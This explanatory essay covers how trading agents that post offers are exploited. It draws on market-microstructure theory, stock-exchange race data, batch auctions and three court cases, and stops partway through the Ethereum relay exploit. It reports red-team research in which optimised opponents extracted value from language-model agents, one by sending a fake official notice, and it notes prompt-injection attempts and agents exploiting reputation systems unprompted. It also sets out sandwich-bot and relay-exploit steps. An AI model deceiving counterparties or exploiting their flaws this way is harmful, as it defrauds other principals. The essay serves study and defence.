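# How AI agents that post offers on shared markets are exploited, and what limits it

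## What an agent risks when it posts an offer

AI agents now buy and sell on behalf of people and firms, called their principals, who keep the gains and bear the losses. Some agents are trading programs on stock exchanges, and others are systems built on language models that haggle over goods in plain text. Many post offers, which means they display terms on a shared platform where others can accept them or make a counteroffer.

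A posted offer lets strangers trade without first having to find each other. But the offer stays the same when market conditions change, until the agent updates it, and anyone on the platform can study how the agent sets its prices and when it changes them. Counterparties can profit by acting faster than the agent, predicting its next step, or feeding it false information. Economists had described the basic problem by 1983.

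### The offer as a free option

Suppose an agent offers to sell one unit of something at 100, which is about what it is worth. News then raises the value to 110. Until the agent withdraws the offer or changes the price, whoever accepts first gains 10, and the principal is 10 worse off than if the agent had kept the unit. If the news had instead lowered the value to 90, nobody would have accepted. So everyone else on the platform has the right, but not the obligation, to buy at 100. This is a call option, which buyers normally pay for, but the agent has given it away for free.

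Copeland and Galai (1983), in *Information Effects on the Bid‐Ask Spread*, applied this idea to market makers, traders who keep offers to buy and to sell posted at the same time and earn the difference in price (the spread). On their account, a market maker's offer to sell gives better-informed traders a call option, and its offer to buy gives them a put, a right to sell at a fixed price. The market maker expects to lose money on these options but earns income from people who trade for other reasons, such as needing cash. It picks the spread that maximizes this income minus the expected loss.

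Suppose an agent offers a unit for sale at 100 + s, and the unit's value then moves from 100 to either 110 or 90 with equal chance. With probability q, the next arrival is an ordinary buyer, who buys whatever the news and pays s more than the unit is worth on average. Otherwise, the arrival watches the news and buys only if the value rises to 110, which costs the principal 10 − s. The agent breaks even when q·s = (1 − q)·½·(10 − s), or s = 10(1 − q)/(1 + q). To break even, it must add about 1.1 to its price if four in five arrivals are ordinary buyers, and about 3.3 if only half are. Doubling the size of the change in value doubles the markup, which is consistent with Copeland and Galai's result that spreads grow with the variance of returns.

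Ordinary buyers pay for part of what an agent loses to better-informed traders. Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, showed that a dealer sets a spread between its buying and selling prices even when it has no other costs and competition has driven its profit to zero, because it has to recover its losses to informed traders from everyone else.

Traders do not need inside information to profit from the option. In the model in Foucault (1999), *Order flow composition and trading costs in a dynamic limit order market*, all traders see the same asset value at the same moment, but a trader cannot revise an offer once she has posted it. This is a simple way to represent the fact that people do not watch the market continuously. If she has posted an offer to buy and the value then falls, the next arrival can sell to her at the old price. Her offer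 is therefore most likely to be accepted when she no longer wants the trade, a problem known as the winner's curse. Traders in the model respond by demanding better prices in volatile markets. Accepting an offer in those markets becomes more expensive, so more traders post offers of their own, and a smaller share of those offers is accepted.

### Exploitation, hard bargaining, fraud and collusion

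Exploitation here means gaining from a predictable weakness in another agent's behaviour, at the expense of that agent's principal. Moral philosophers usually also require unfairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them, and notes that a chess player who attacks a hole in the opponent's defence does nothing wrong. It also recounts John Locke's case of a distressed ship whose captain is charged 5,000 pounds for an anchor that sells for 100. Locke considers this unjust because the just price is the going market rate. By that test, a buyer who takes an agent's offer at 100 just after the market rate rises has paid less than the just price, but the rate had only just moved and the seller named the price. People disagree about such cases in practice. Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg's *The New Stock Market* describes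 the public furor over high-frequency traders, whom critics accuse of using their speed to take advantage of others. The wider definition used here leaves fairness open, so that losses can be measured without first settling whether they were deserved.

Hard bargaining differs from exploitation because it needs no flaw on the other side. A buyer with a good alternative who refuses to pay more than 60 will get a low price even from a competent seller. A rough test is whether the gain would remain if the target corrected its behaviour. The test is rough because the same words can be used to bargain hard or to exploit a flaw. Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, used an automated search to refine an opponent's instructions so that the opponent earned as much as possible from a fixed language-model agent. The resulting opponents relied mostly on urgency, plausible-sounding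 constraints and claims about the rules, much of which would look harmless in a transcript. Wang and colleagues therefore call an opponent adversarial if it reliably worsens the target's result, whatever its messages look like. That definition is sensible for a security test, but on its own it would also count anyone who negotiates well as an adversary.

Fraud depends on a false statement, but plenty of exploitation involves no statement at all. In sniping on an exchange, for example, a fast trader accepts an outdated offer before its owner can withdraw it. With language-model agents, there can be a false statement but doubt about who is responsible for it. One of the opponents in Wang and colleagues' study, bidding in an auction for an item worth 30 to each bidder, sent a fake official notice that any bid above 3 would count as zero. It would be hard to call this anything but fraud if a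 person did it, but when an agent does it, it is less clear whose fraud it is. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, classes both misrepresentation and "policy exploitation" (spotting a flaw in the counterparty agent and building a strategy around it) as deceptive bargaining. It notes that either can emerge while the agent runs, without its principal having specified it or even being aware of it.

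Sellers who collude to keep prices high, by contrast, take money from buyers in general, and they don't need any buyer to have a particular flaw. Reid and colleagues note that the organisation running a colluding agent typically benefits from the collusion, which is one reason it may not look very hard for it.

Several parties can exploit the same weak agent without agreeing to do so. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a platform that ranks products, six sellers who write the descriptions, and an AI buyer that favours products near the top of the list. The platform and sellers learned separately by trial and error. Consumer surplus (the quality of the chosen product minus its price) fell by 27.0 per cent when only the platform learned, rose by 9.6 per cent when only the sellers learned, and fell by 37.1 per cent when both did. Affonso calls this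 vertical tacit collusion, but it fits the definition of exploitation at least as well, since Affonso reports that the effect disappears once the buyer's biases are removed. The buyer was a formula calibrated to measured biases of language models rather than an actual model, so the percentages apply only to the simulation.

### Measuring the loss

On an exchange, the usual tool is the markout, which compares the price at which someone accepted an offer with the market price a little later. If the agent sold at 100 and the market price soon rises to 110, the markout is minus 10. *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this measure in its simulations, where an offer at the best price earns about half a tick (a tick is the smallest price step) when prices are stable. A run of bad markouts shows that an agent sells before prices rise and buys before they fall, but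 it cannot show whether anyone planned this.

Two natural comparisons help identify exploitation. The first compares the agent's result with what it would have earned from a counterparty that did not look for weaknesses. Wang and colleagues made this comparison by running the same opponent before and after a search for weaknesses. In one of their games, two players split 100 and each has a private cost of 30, leaving 40 to share. Before the search, the opponent took between 20 and 22 on average from each of six target models, close to an even split. Afterwards it took between 39 and 65. The target that gave up 65, GPT-OSS-120B, was accepting a loss of 25 when refusing would have cost it nothing, which is a clear failure whatever counts as a fair share.

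This comparison has a blind spot, though. An agent that always opens at half the proper price loses to everybody, including counterparties who look for nothing, and the difference between before and after would be close to zero. The other comparison, with an equally capable counterparty, catches that case. Game theorists have a precise version for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026), in *StratFormer*, define the exploitability of a strategy σ as

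$$\varepsilon(\sigma) = v_{opp}(BR(\sigma), \sigma) - v^{*}_{opp}$$

where the first term is the opponent's expected payoff from the best possible reply to σ, and the second is the opponent's payoff in equilibrium, when neither side can do better by changing strategy. An exploitability of zero means that no opponent, however clever, can gain anything extra.

Exploitability is an upper limit on what an exploiter can gain, and real exploiters may gain much less. Caen and colleagues trained a network to model and exploit opponents in a six-card form of poker. Against an opponent that raised far too often, with an exploitability of 1.26 big blinds (a standard betting unit) per hand, the network won 0.84 per hand, while equilibrium play on the same cards won 0.02. Against one that called too often, with an exploitability of 0.53, the network had no measurable advantage over equilibrium play. Against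 a milder version of the same caller, it won 0.17 less per hand than equilibrium play, so looking for weaknesses can cost the exploiter money.

In larger games nobody can compute the best reply to an agent, so researchers train an exploiter against it and measure how much the exploiter wins. In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020), a trained exploiter scored at least 54 per cent against one fixed agent in a seven-player board game where an even share is 14.3 per cent. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), which used the bluffing game Liar's Poker, the exploiter's winnings fell from about 1.0 to about 0.25 units a round as its target received more training. Both results are lower bounds on what an exploiter could win, because a better one might have won more. In any test that an agent "survives", a low score for the exploiter may only mean that the search was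 weak.

### Four openings

The cases in the following sections depend on four weaknesses. One is slow reaction, as in the example of the offer at 100. An agent that can predict price moves still has this weakness. Lehalle and Mounjid (2016), in *Limit Order Strategic Placement with Adverse Selection Risk*, modelled a trader who predicts price moves from the balance of buying and selling interest. They found that delay reduces the value of the prediction, because the trader needs time to cancel an offer and post it again.

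An agent that responds quickly can still be exploited if its responses are predictable. If a seller's price always drops as the deadline approaches, a buyer can get a better price by waiting. In *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chang (2020) trained neural networks against negotiating programs whose concessions depended on the time, and the networks learned to exploit them. Predictability is probably the hardest of the four risks to remove, since an agent that follows any sensible policy is somewhat predictable.

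An agent also risks trusting false signals. Trading agents infer supply and demand from what others do, for instance from the order book, an exchange's list of standing offers. In spoofing, a trader places sell orders that he intends to cancel. Others read them as selling pressure and lower their prices, and he buys at the lower price before withdrawing the orders.

Trust in messages or promises is a risk mostly for agents that read text. A counterparty may falsely claim to have finished a job. It may also deal honestly for a long time and then defect when the stakes are highest, which Reid and colleagues call last-mile betrayal. Prompt injection, which is text written so that a language-model agent treats it as an instruction, exploits the same trust. Reid and colleagues cite a count of 506 injection attempts in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents.

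### Who does the exploiting

The exploiter may be a person who notices a pattern and waits for it to recur, or a program with fixed, handwritten rules, such as "buy whenever an offer lags the latest price by more than the fee". Such a program can be extremely fast, but it exploits only the weaknesses its programmer foresaw, and a change in the target can make it useless until someone rewrites it.

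The exploiter may also be a learned agent, one whose behaviour comes from training or from adapting to experience. Some learned agents train against a target. Wang and colleagues' search counts as training, although it never altered the model. It generated variants of the opponent's instructions, played each against the target, kept those with the highest average profit and repeated the process. This kind of exploiter needs many rounds with the target or a copy of it. Other language models improvise a tactic during the exchange. In the simulated shops of *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), language-model agents exploited gaps in the reputation system without being told to. An improviser needs no practice against its target, but it may not find the best attack.

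The two kinds overlap. Caen and colleagues' poker network trained on fifty opponents, and during play it also keeps count of how often the current one folds, calls and raises. Opponents can exploit this tracking. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) points out that an opponent can play one way at first, let the exploiter model that behaviour, and then switch to profit from the exploiter's response.

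### Four kinds of defence

A principal can change its agent without anyone's permission. The agent can quote wider spreads, cancel faster or offer less at once. In the simulations in *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning*, offers at the second-best price were shielded from adverse moves, unlike offers at the best price, but presumably resulted in fewer trades. For language-model agents, the change can be as simple as adding a few instructions. Wang and colleagues had each target model summarise its own worst episodes as a short list of rules, which were put at the start of its prompt. Against the same opponent, GPT-OSS-120B went from losing 25 per game to earning 7. It is harder to tell whether such rules would still work against an opponent that keeps searching for ways to exploit the agent.

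Changing the protocol means changing what two agents exchange and what each can check. Reid and colleagues list smart contracts, which use code to make a promise binding, and cryptographic certificates that let a buyer prove it has enough funds without revealing its balance. These help against false claims and broken promises, but they don't help an agent whose genuine, binding offer is out of date.

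The more direct remedy is to change the market rule, by which the platform decides who trades with whom, in what order and at what price. A batch auction, for example, collects orders over an interval and executes them together at one price, so being first within the interval brings no advantage. Changing how products are ranked can also help. In Affonso's simulation, the sellers' manipulation harmed consumers only when the platform ranked products purely by what sellers paid. Consumers were slightly better off at every lower weight on payment that he tested. But the platform has to choose to make the change, and in that simulation it profited from the ranking that harmed consumers.

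The law can impose rules that a platform or trader would never adopt voluntarily, and it can make an exploiter pay. But it acts after the exploitation has happened and, as Reid and colleagues say of dispute resolution in general, only at human speed. It also has to distinguish a trader who manipulated a predictable program from one who merely understood it, which the economic definition of exploitation does not do.

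## Stale offers on stock exchanges and the batch auction

Most stock exchanges run a continuous order book, in which a computer processes messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. When news makes an offer stale, its owner sends a message to withdraw it while other traders send messages to accept it. If the exchange processes another trader's message first, that trader has sniped the offer.

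### Why speed does not solve the problem

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argued in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that this design makes market makers lose money even on news that everybody sees at the same moment, in addition to what they lose to better-informed traders.

Suppose five trading firms own equally fast equipment. One of them makes the market in a share worth 100, offering to sell at 100.10 and to buy at 99.90. The price of a related contract then jumps in Chicago, and all five firms work out at the same instant that the share is now worth 100.60. The market maker sends a message to withdraw its offer to sell. Each of the other four sends a message to buy at 100.10, since it gains 0.50 if its message arrives first and loses nothing if it arrives too late. The five messages reach the exchange almost together, but the exchange processes them one at a time. If small random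 delays decide the order, the withdrawal comes first only one time in five.

Faster equipment helps a firm only until its rivals buy it too. After that, the market maker again wins one race in five, and all five firms have paid for the upgrade. Because the exchange's rules make it profitable to be first, firms have a reason to keep spending on speed however fast they already are.

To recover these losses, the market maker sets each of its prices a distance h from the share's value, which makes its spread 2h. Suppose that ordinary investors trade ten units an hour with it, and that public news moves the share's value by 0.60, up or down, twice an hour. Investors then bring in 10h an hour, and stale offers are worth 2(0.60 − h) an hour to whoever wins the races. The market maker loses four-fifths of that second amount. It could instead leave market making to another firm and become a sniper,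 who wins one-fifth of it. Firms are willing to do either job only if both pay the same:

$$10h - \tfrac{4}{5}\cdot 2(0.60-h) = \tfrac{1}{5}\cdot 2(0.60-h)$$

This gives h = 0.10, which matches the offers at 99.90 and 100.10. The market maker collects 1.00 an hour from investors and loses 0.80 of it to the snipers, so each of the five firms earns 0.20. With ten firms, each would earn 0.10 but investors would still pay 1.00, so more competition among fast firms doesn't make trading cheaper. More frequent news makes trading more expensive, with h rising to about 0.17 at four jumps an hour. The market maker in this example has no other costs, so without sniping, competition would reduce the gap between the two offers to zero.

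### What the races cost in London

For a long time nobody could measure these races properly, because ordinary market data leave out the losers, whose attempts to accept an offer that has already gone don't change the order book. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, used the London Stock Exchange's message records, which include failed attempts to trade or withdraw an offer. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority used its legal powers to obtain the records, which covered 43 trading days in 2015, about 350 large companies and some 2.2 billion messages.

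The researchers counted an event as a race when at least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side, and some succeeded while others failed. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the second participant could not have been reacting to the first. The time allowed between messages averaged about 200 millionths of a second.

The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The most common winning margin was between 5 and 10 millionths of a second. Together, the races in an average share lasted 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for about 22 per cent of trading volume.

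Market makers tried to withdraw their offers less often than the picture of one withdrawal racing several acceptances implies. Within half a millisecond of a race's start, Aquilina and colleagues counted on average 3.07 attempts to accept and only 0.40 attempts to withdraw. At least half of the races contained no attempt to withdraw, presumably because the owner of the offer was too slow to try. Snipers won about 90 per cent of races. Six firms accounted for 82 per cent of wins, and they did about 80 per cent of the accepting in races but supplied only 42 per cent of the offers accepted. Firms that posted offers, including the fastest, lost money on them in races and made a modest profit on them elsewhere.

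About 12 per cent of the races may have been triggered by an unusually attractive offer rather than outside news. In these races, the best posted price had moved within the previous 100 millionths of a second, in a direction that suggests a program trading for an investor had posted such an offer and fast traders then raced to accept it. An agent can apparently set off a race to trade against it by pricing its offer too generously.

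A single race was worth about £2 on average. Across all trading, winnings came to 42 pence per £10,000 traded. Aquilina and colleagues say that ordinary households saving for retirement need not worry about this. They also estimate that the races cost about £60 million a year in Britain and, if other countries are similar, about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. They estimate that ending the races would cut investors' cost of trading, measured by the spread, by 17 per cent.

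I would trust the frequency of the races more than the global bill, which extrapolates from nine weeks on one exchange.

 

The result also depends on how close together messages must be to count as a race. The saving for investors falls to 7 per cent with a window of 0.05 milliseconds and rises to about 42 per cent with a window of 3 milliseconds. Judged by markouts, the winner lost money in about a fifth of the races, so some of what looks like sniping is a gamble on a noisy signal. The worldwide estimate may be too low, because it leaves out futures, bonds and currencies, where traders also race.

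### Batch auctions and speed bumps

Budish and colleagues proposed that exchanges replace continuous trading with very frequent batch auctions, for example one every tenth of a second. Trades in each auction would take place at the price where supply meets demand.

The batch auction protects the owner of a stale offer in two ways, as *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (2020) explains. The market maker has until the end of the interval to withdraw the offer, so it no longer has to beat four rivals by a few millionths of a second. If it fails to withdraw, the snipers have to outbid each other. In the example above, a sniper who bids 100.10 loses to one who bids 100.30. Competition pushes the auction price towards 100.60, so the market maker sells at roughly what the share is now worth.

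An asymmetric speed bump is a smaller change that keeps the continuous order book. The exchange briefly delays any order that would accept a posted offer but processes withdrawals at once. A delay of one millisecond would be ample for a market maker that usually loses races by less than a tenth of a millisecond. Delaying every message equally would not help, since the messages would still arrive in the same order. But a speed bump doesn't change the price at which a stale offer trades, so a market maker that needs longer than the delay to withdraw its offer still sells at 100.10.

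A program that calls a language model may need seconds to read a news item and decide what to do, so neither a millisecond's head start nor a tenth of a second would give it time to withdraw its offer. In a batch auction, competition among the snipers could still get the program a fair price.

That protection fails if only one sniper arrives in time for an auction. *Speed and Learning in High-Frequency Auctions* (2020) models fast traders who compete to trade on stale offers, and finds that when auctions are more frequent, each one is more likely to have only one fast trader. Without competition, that trader can keep most of the gain. Longer intervals help because they give more fast traders time to arrive. Fast traders in the model still profit less from their information under batch auctions than under continuous trading.

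### Delay, thin trading and the last instant

Longer intervals also mean more waiting. With an auction every tenth of a second, an order waits a twentieth of a second on average, which hardly matters to someone buying shares for a pension. It matters more to a firm that buys on one exchange and sells on another, because the price on the second exchange can move while the firm waits to learn whether it has bought. The problem would shrink if both exchanges held their auctions at the same times, but that requires competitors to coordinate.

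Critics also worry that splitting the day into thousands of auctions would leave too few orders in each. This is less of a problem if unfilled offers carry over to the next auction, since a buyer and a seller then don't have to arrive in the same tenth of a second. Total volume might well fall, because many of the trades now won in races happen only because an offer is stale. Investors would not miss those trades, but exchanges that charge a fee on each trade might lose revenue.

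Traders also have a reason to wait until the end of each interval, when they have the latest news. A faster trader can still react to news that arrives too late for everyone else. But if auctions run every tenth of a second, news arrives at random, and one firm is 100 millionths of a second faster than another, its speed matters for about one news item in a thousand, whereas on a continuous exchange it matters every time the two firms race. If two fast firms both catch the late news, they still have to bid against each other.

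### Why large exchanges have not switched

The journal version of the paper on exchange competition, *Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, reports that large established exchanges have not embraced the batch auction. They have some reason not to, because they sell fast data feeds and space for traders' computers close to their own, and both would lose value if a few millionths of a second stopped mattering. Aquilina and colleagues note that the firms and others who profit from the speed race have a strong incentive to preserve it.

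Speed bumps have had more attention from regulators than batch auctions. Aquilina and colleagues list proposals from the Investors' Exchange in 2015, the Chicago Stock Exchange in 2016, and Cboe EDGA, ICE Futures and the London Metal Exchange in 2019, but found no broad agreement among regulators about what to do. The 17 per cent saving is a prediction from data on continuous trading, so a market that switched to batch auctions could save more or less.

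Investors on Euronext Amsterdam have moved towards the batch auction held at the end of each day, which is some indirect evidence that they like auctions. *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that the continuous order book's share of trading in large companies fell from 65 per cent to under 45 per cent between 2020 and 2025, excluding firms that trade for themselves. The shift is weak evidence that investors were trying to avoid snipers, because many funds want the closing price that others measure their performance against. A daily auction also differs a great deal from one held ten times a second.

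Chen and colleagues also mention Feeding America, a charity network that distributes donated food through daily rounds of sealed bids. The network has no high-speed traders, but it batches bids for a similar reason, so that food banks without staff to watch an auction all day can compete with those that have them.

### Transaction order on blockchain exchanges

On many blockchain exchanges, traders compete for position in the sequence in which orders execute. They send their orders to a public waiting area, and whoever assembles the next block of transactions decides the sequence. Bots can read a waiting order and pay to have their own transactions placed before and after it.

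Suppose that a pool holds 1,000 tokens and 100,000 dollars, and that a formula sets prices by keeping the product of the two amounts constant. A buyer who spends 10,000 dollars gets 90.9 tokens, at an average price of 110. Her order also states the worst average price she will accept, say 132. A bot that sees the order spends 10,000 dollars first, gets the 90.9 tokens itself and drives up the price. Her order then executes at exactly 132 and brings her only 75.8 tokens. The bot sells its tokens back to the pool for about 11,800 dollars, a profit of 1,800 before fees. Her limit of 132 was in effect a posted offer, and the bot made her trade at the worst price she had agreed to. (Such bots are predictable too, which led to a prosecution that the next section describes.)

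If the exchange executes all the orders in a batch at one price, the bot buys and sells at that price and gains nothing by surrounding her. Another remedy is to hide the contents of orders, for example by encrypting them, until the sequence is fixed, so that the bot cannot tell which orders are worth surrounding. Both remedies still require trusting someone, because whoever assembles a batch may be able to leave orders out, and anyone who can decrypt hidden orders early can trade on them.

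### A simulated market with slow traders

Chen and colleagues tested batch trading in a simulated prediction market, where contracts pay out if a given event happens. They wrote down their hypotheses and measures before running the simulations and reported the predictions that failed. Each simulated world had up to 60 contracts on whether a dataset would be released within 12 days. Ten participants traded through strong agents and ten through weak ones, which counted repeated reports as new evidence. Ten slow traders had only private information and traded in 30 per cent of time steps.

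Everyone traded with an automated market maker. A sponsor covered the market maker's losses up to a limit, so all three groups could make money at once. Under continuous trading, agents acted before slow traders in every step, while under batch trading all orders in a step executed together at one price.

Across 40 worlds that the researchers had not used to tune the design, batch trading turned the slow traders' average loss of 3.4 into a profit of 9.2. It also raised the market objective, a score that rewards accurate final prices and penalises contracts settled wrongly, from 2.53 to 4.69. When the researchers removed the slow traders, the two rules gave the same results.

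Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the slow traders' disadvantage was an assumption, and that the benefit of batching depends on agents acting first under continuous trading. The simulation therefore shows that batching can remove this kind of speed advantage, but not how large the advantage is in a real market. The harm it covers also differs slightly from sniping, because the automated market maker posted the prices and the slow traders lost because they arrived after agents had moved them.

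The researchers then replaced the agents' formulas for reading news with two language models, Claude Sonnet and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, in six of the worlds. When the market paid only for new evidence, batch trading raised the market objective in all six, by an average of 1.09 (give or take 0.27). But it no longer protected the slow traders, whose profit fell by 0.83 (give or take 0.63). Chen and colleagues argue that the Claude models' beliefs were more moderate than the formulas', so their trades did not run far ahead of the slow traders and there was little harm for batching to prevent.

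That explanation is plausible, but six worlds are too few to settle it, and the researchers call this part a pilot. The "Claude agents" only read generated news items and gave a probability for each day, and the simulation replayed those probabilities under each trading rule. Neither model could choose its own orders, notice that slow traders were lagging, or change its approach when the rule changed. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a language model would do if it were trying to profit from slower traders.

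The market's payment rule also affected how much principals gained from having the better model. When the market paid only for new evidence, principals with Sonnet earned 12.5 ± 2.6 more per run than those with Haiku. When it paid for every report, including repeats, the gap was 2.9 ± 3.9, too small to distinguish from zero.

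## Three court cases about trading against predictable programs

A trader who knows how a program will respond can profit from it without being faster than the program. Courts in Norway, Singapore and the United States have each ruled on whether such a gain was lawful or whether a trade should stand. In all three cases, the side that made the money largely won, though for different reasons.

### Moving Timber Hill's prices in Oslo

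Timber Hill was the market-making subsidiary of the American broker Interactive Brokers. Its program posted offers to buy and sell Norwegian shares and adjusted its prices in response to trades. Two day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, independently worked out how the program reacted, according to Information Age. Larsen told a Norwegian newspaper that the system was "fairly obvious" after a few trades against it.

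Small trades can move such a program's prices. Suppose it raises both its buying and selling prices by 0.10 whenever someone buys from it, however few shares they take, and lowers both by 0.10 whenever someone sells to it.

| Trade | Shares | Price per share | Program's prices afterwards (buys at / sells at) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 10.00 / 10.10 |
| Trader buys | 1,000 | 10.10 | 10.10 / 10.20 |
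| Trader buys | 100 | 10.20 | 10.20 / 10.30 |
| Trader buys | 100 | 10.30 | 10.30 / 10.40 |
| Trader buys | 100 | 10.40 | 10.40 / 10.50 |
| Trader buys | 100 | 10.50 | 10.50 / 10.60 |
| Trader sells | 1,400 | 10.50 | 10.40 / 10.50 |

The trader pays 14,240, receives 14,700 and gains 460 at the program's expense. Most of the gain comes from the first 1,000 shares, because the four small purchases raise the price at which the program will buy those shares back. If the program instead moved its prices in proportion to the size of the trade, by 0.10 per 1,000 shares bought, the same trades would earn the trader only 10. It is unclear whether Timber Hill made this kind of change after the case.

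Norwegian prosecutors charged the two men with market manipulation, which carried a sentence of up to six years, over their trading in three companies between November 2007 and March 2008 (Finextra, *Norwegian day traders accused of breaking Timber Hill algo and manipulating prices*). A court convicted both in 2010. Veiby, who had made the most trades, received a suspended sentence of 120 days and a fine of about £18,000. Larsen received a suspended sentence of 90 days and a fine of about £11,500 (*Norwegian traders convicted for outsmarting US stock broker algorithm*). The fines roughly matched what the men had made from the trades (Finextra, *Norwegian day traders convicted of breaking algo and manipulating prices*).

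The prosecutors argued that the trades gave "false and misleading signals about supply, demand and prices", as quoted in AmCham Norway's *Norwegian day traders cleared of wrongdoing*. This argument has some merit, because in the example the price rises by about five per cent although nothing has happened to the company, and an investor who saw only the new price might take it for real demand. Veiby's lawyer accepted that his client could predict how the program would change its prices, but denied that this made Veiby responsible for what the program did.

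The traders won on appeal. The prosecutors then took the case to the Supreme Court, which cleared the men in 2012 by three votes to two, according to Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case*. One of the court's reasons was that they had traded openly. Their purchases were real, unlike a spoofer's orders, and anyone could see them. The ruling left Timber Hill, the program's owner, to bear the loss caused by its predictability. But one different vote would have upheld the manipulation charge, so the case offers limited reassurance to anyone planning to do the same elsewhere.

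Larsen said after the case that he was still taking advantage of trading programs. He told the Financial Times that the bank UBS had recently forgotten to set a minimum price on one of its programs, and that he had bought shares cheaply from it. UBS called to ask him to reverse the trade, and he declined.

### A default price on a Singapore exchange

In the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the trader who profited had not been looking for a weakness. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market maker, by its own estimate making about 98 per cent of market-making trades. B2C2, another market maker on the exchange, sold ether for bitcoin through a program that set its prices based on the other offers in the order book.

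On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update its market-making program. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, so it stopped posting offers in this market. Traders used up the remaining offers, and by 19 April the order book was almost empty.

Two customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange valued borrowers' positions by what it would cost to close them at the prices on offer. With so few offers left, it wrongly concluded that the two might not be able to repay, and it automatically began buying ether on their behalf at the best price available, however high.

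B2C2's program, meanwhile, had too few offers to work out a price. Its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had set a default price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when the order book was empty. Without a default, the program would have stopped running. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin per ether. The program posted offers at or just below 10, and the exchange accepted them for its two customers. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin at the going rate, for about 3,092 bitcoin.

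Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it. Quoine's terms described a filled order as irreversible, and the Court of Appeal found nothing in the contract that let Quoine cancel. Quoine had posted a notice on its website the month before, warning that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the trial judge held that the notice was not part of the contract.

Quoine also argued that the trades were invalid because the buyers had made a mistake. A court can undo a contract for unilateral mistake if one side misunderstood a term and the other side knew it or, in some circumstances, ought to have known. The trial judge accepted that a co-founder of Pulsar had believed its trades would take place near the market price. It was difficult to decide what B2C2 knew, because nobody there had seen the trades before they happened.

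Quoine argued that if the buyers and B2C2 had met in person on an exchange floor, a human seller offered 250 times the going rate would have realised that something was wrong. The trial judge rejected this comparison as artificial because both sides had chosen to trade through programs. He looked instead at what B2C2's programmer, Boonen, knew when he wrote the program. The program was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so everything it did followed from Boonen's instructions.

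Boonen knew that the program would post the default price if the order book emptied, but the judge found that he never saw a real possibility that anyone would accept it. He had lowered the default twice, from "a very high number" to 50 and then to 10. The judge called the design opportunistic but not sinister. The majority on appeal also found that Boonen had not foreseen the mistake. Asia Law Network cites his email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently" as evidence of his innocence, because someone who had set a trap would be unlikely to report it to the target.

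The Court of Appeal widened the period over which the programmer's knowledge counts. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* explains that judges should consider what the programmer knew from the writing of the program up to the moment of the contract. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) summarises the two-part test they should then apply. The test requires that the programmer knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and that he acted to take advantage of the mistake.

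So a programmer could lose the trades if they set the price at 10 hoping to catch forced buyers. They could also lose them if they chose the price innocently but later noticed that the exchange was malfunctioning and left the program running to profit from it. *Algorithmic contracts*, an article on the case, describes both possibilities.

Lord Mance, the only one of the five judges to dissent, thought that a court should be able to set a contract aside if the mistake would be obvious to a reasonable person. On that view, Boonen's thinking when he chose the default matters much less. Anyone who looked at a price 250 times the going rate would suspect a malfunction, and B2C2 would not keep its windfall merely because its program could not detect that the price was abnormal.

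I find Mance's approach fairer to the mistaken buyer, but it makes completed trades less certain. Prices in a crisis can be extreme without anyone having made a mistake, so a seller who received an extreme price would have to wait for a court to decide whether a mistake had caused it. The weakness of the majority's rule is that a firm can keep an absurd gain if its programmer had not thought about how it might arise.

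The trades took the money from Pulsar and Tomita, whose accounts went below zero. Quoine returned it by cancelling the trades. The court then rejected B2C2's claim that Quoine held the bitcoin on trust for it, but held Quoine liable to B2C2 for breach of contract, with damages to be assessed later. The risk therefore fell on the platform, whose error had started the chain of events and whose terms had promised that trades were final.

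Any changes Quoine made afterwards are harder to establish than what would have prevented the loss. A limit on how far the price of a forced purchase could differ from prices on other exchanges would have prevented it. A properly agreed term allowing Quoine to cancel trades would also have prevented it, though traders would then have had to trust Quoine to use the term fairly.

### Bait for bots on Ethereum

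The third was a criminal case against two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, who set out to trap other traders' programs. In April 2023 they took about $25 million on the Ethereum blockchain from sandwich bots, which trade just before and after other people's waiting orders.

The brothers ran a validator, one of the computers that take turns to propose the next block of transactions. A validator normally has to sign a commitment to a block before it can see the contents. Until then, an intermediary called a relay keeps them hidden, which prevents the validator from stealing the trades inside. BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum* and UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in $25M Ethereum case* describe how the brothers got around this:

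1. Shortly before their validator's turn, they placed eight purchases in the public waiting area as bait. Bots arranged to buy the same tokens first and sell them afterwards.
2. A relay called Ultrasound offered the validator a block containing the bots' trades. The validator signed for it, but with two required fields set to zero, which made the block invalid. The relay did not check the fields and released the contents.
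3. The Ethereum network rejected the invalid block, which gave the brothers time to propose another. They kept the bots' purchases in the new block but replaced their own purchases with sales.
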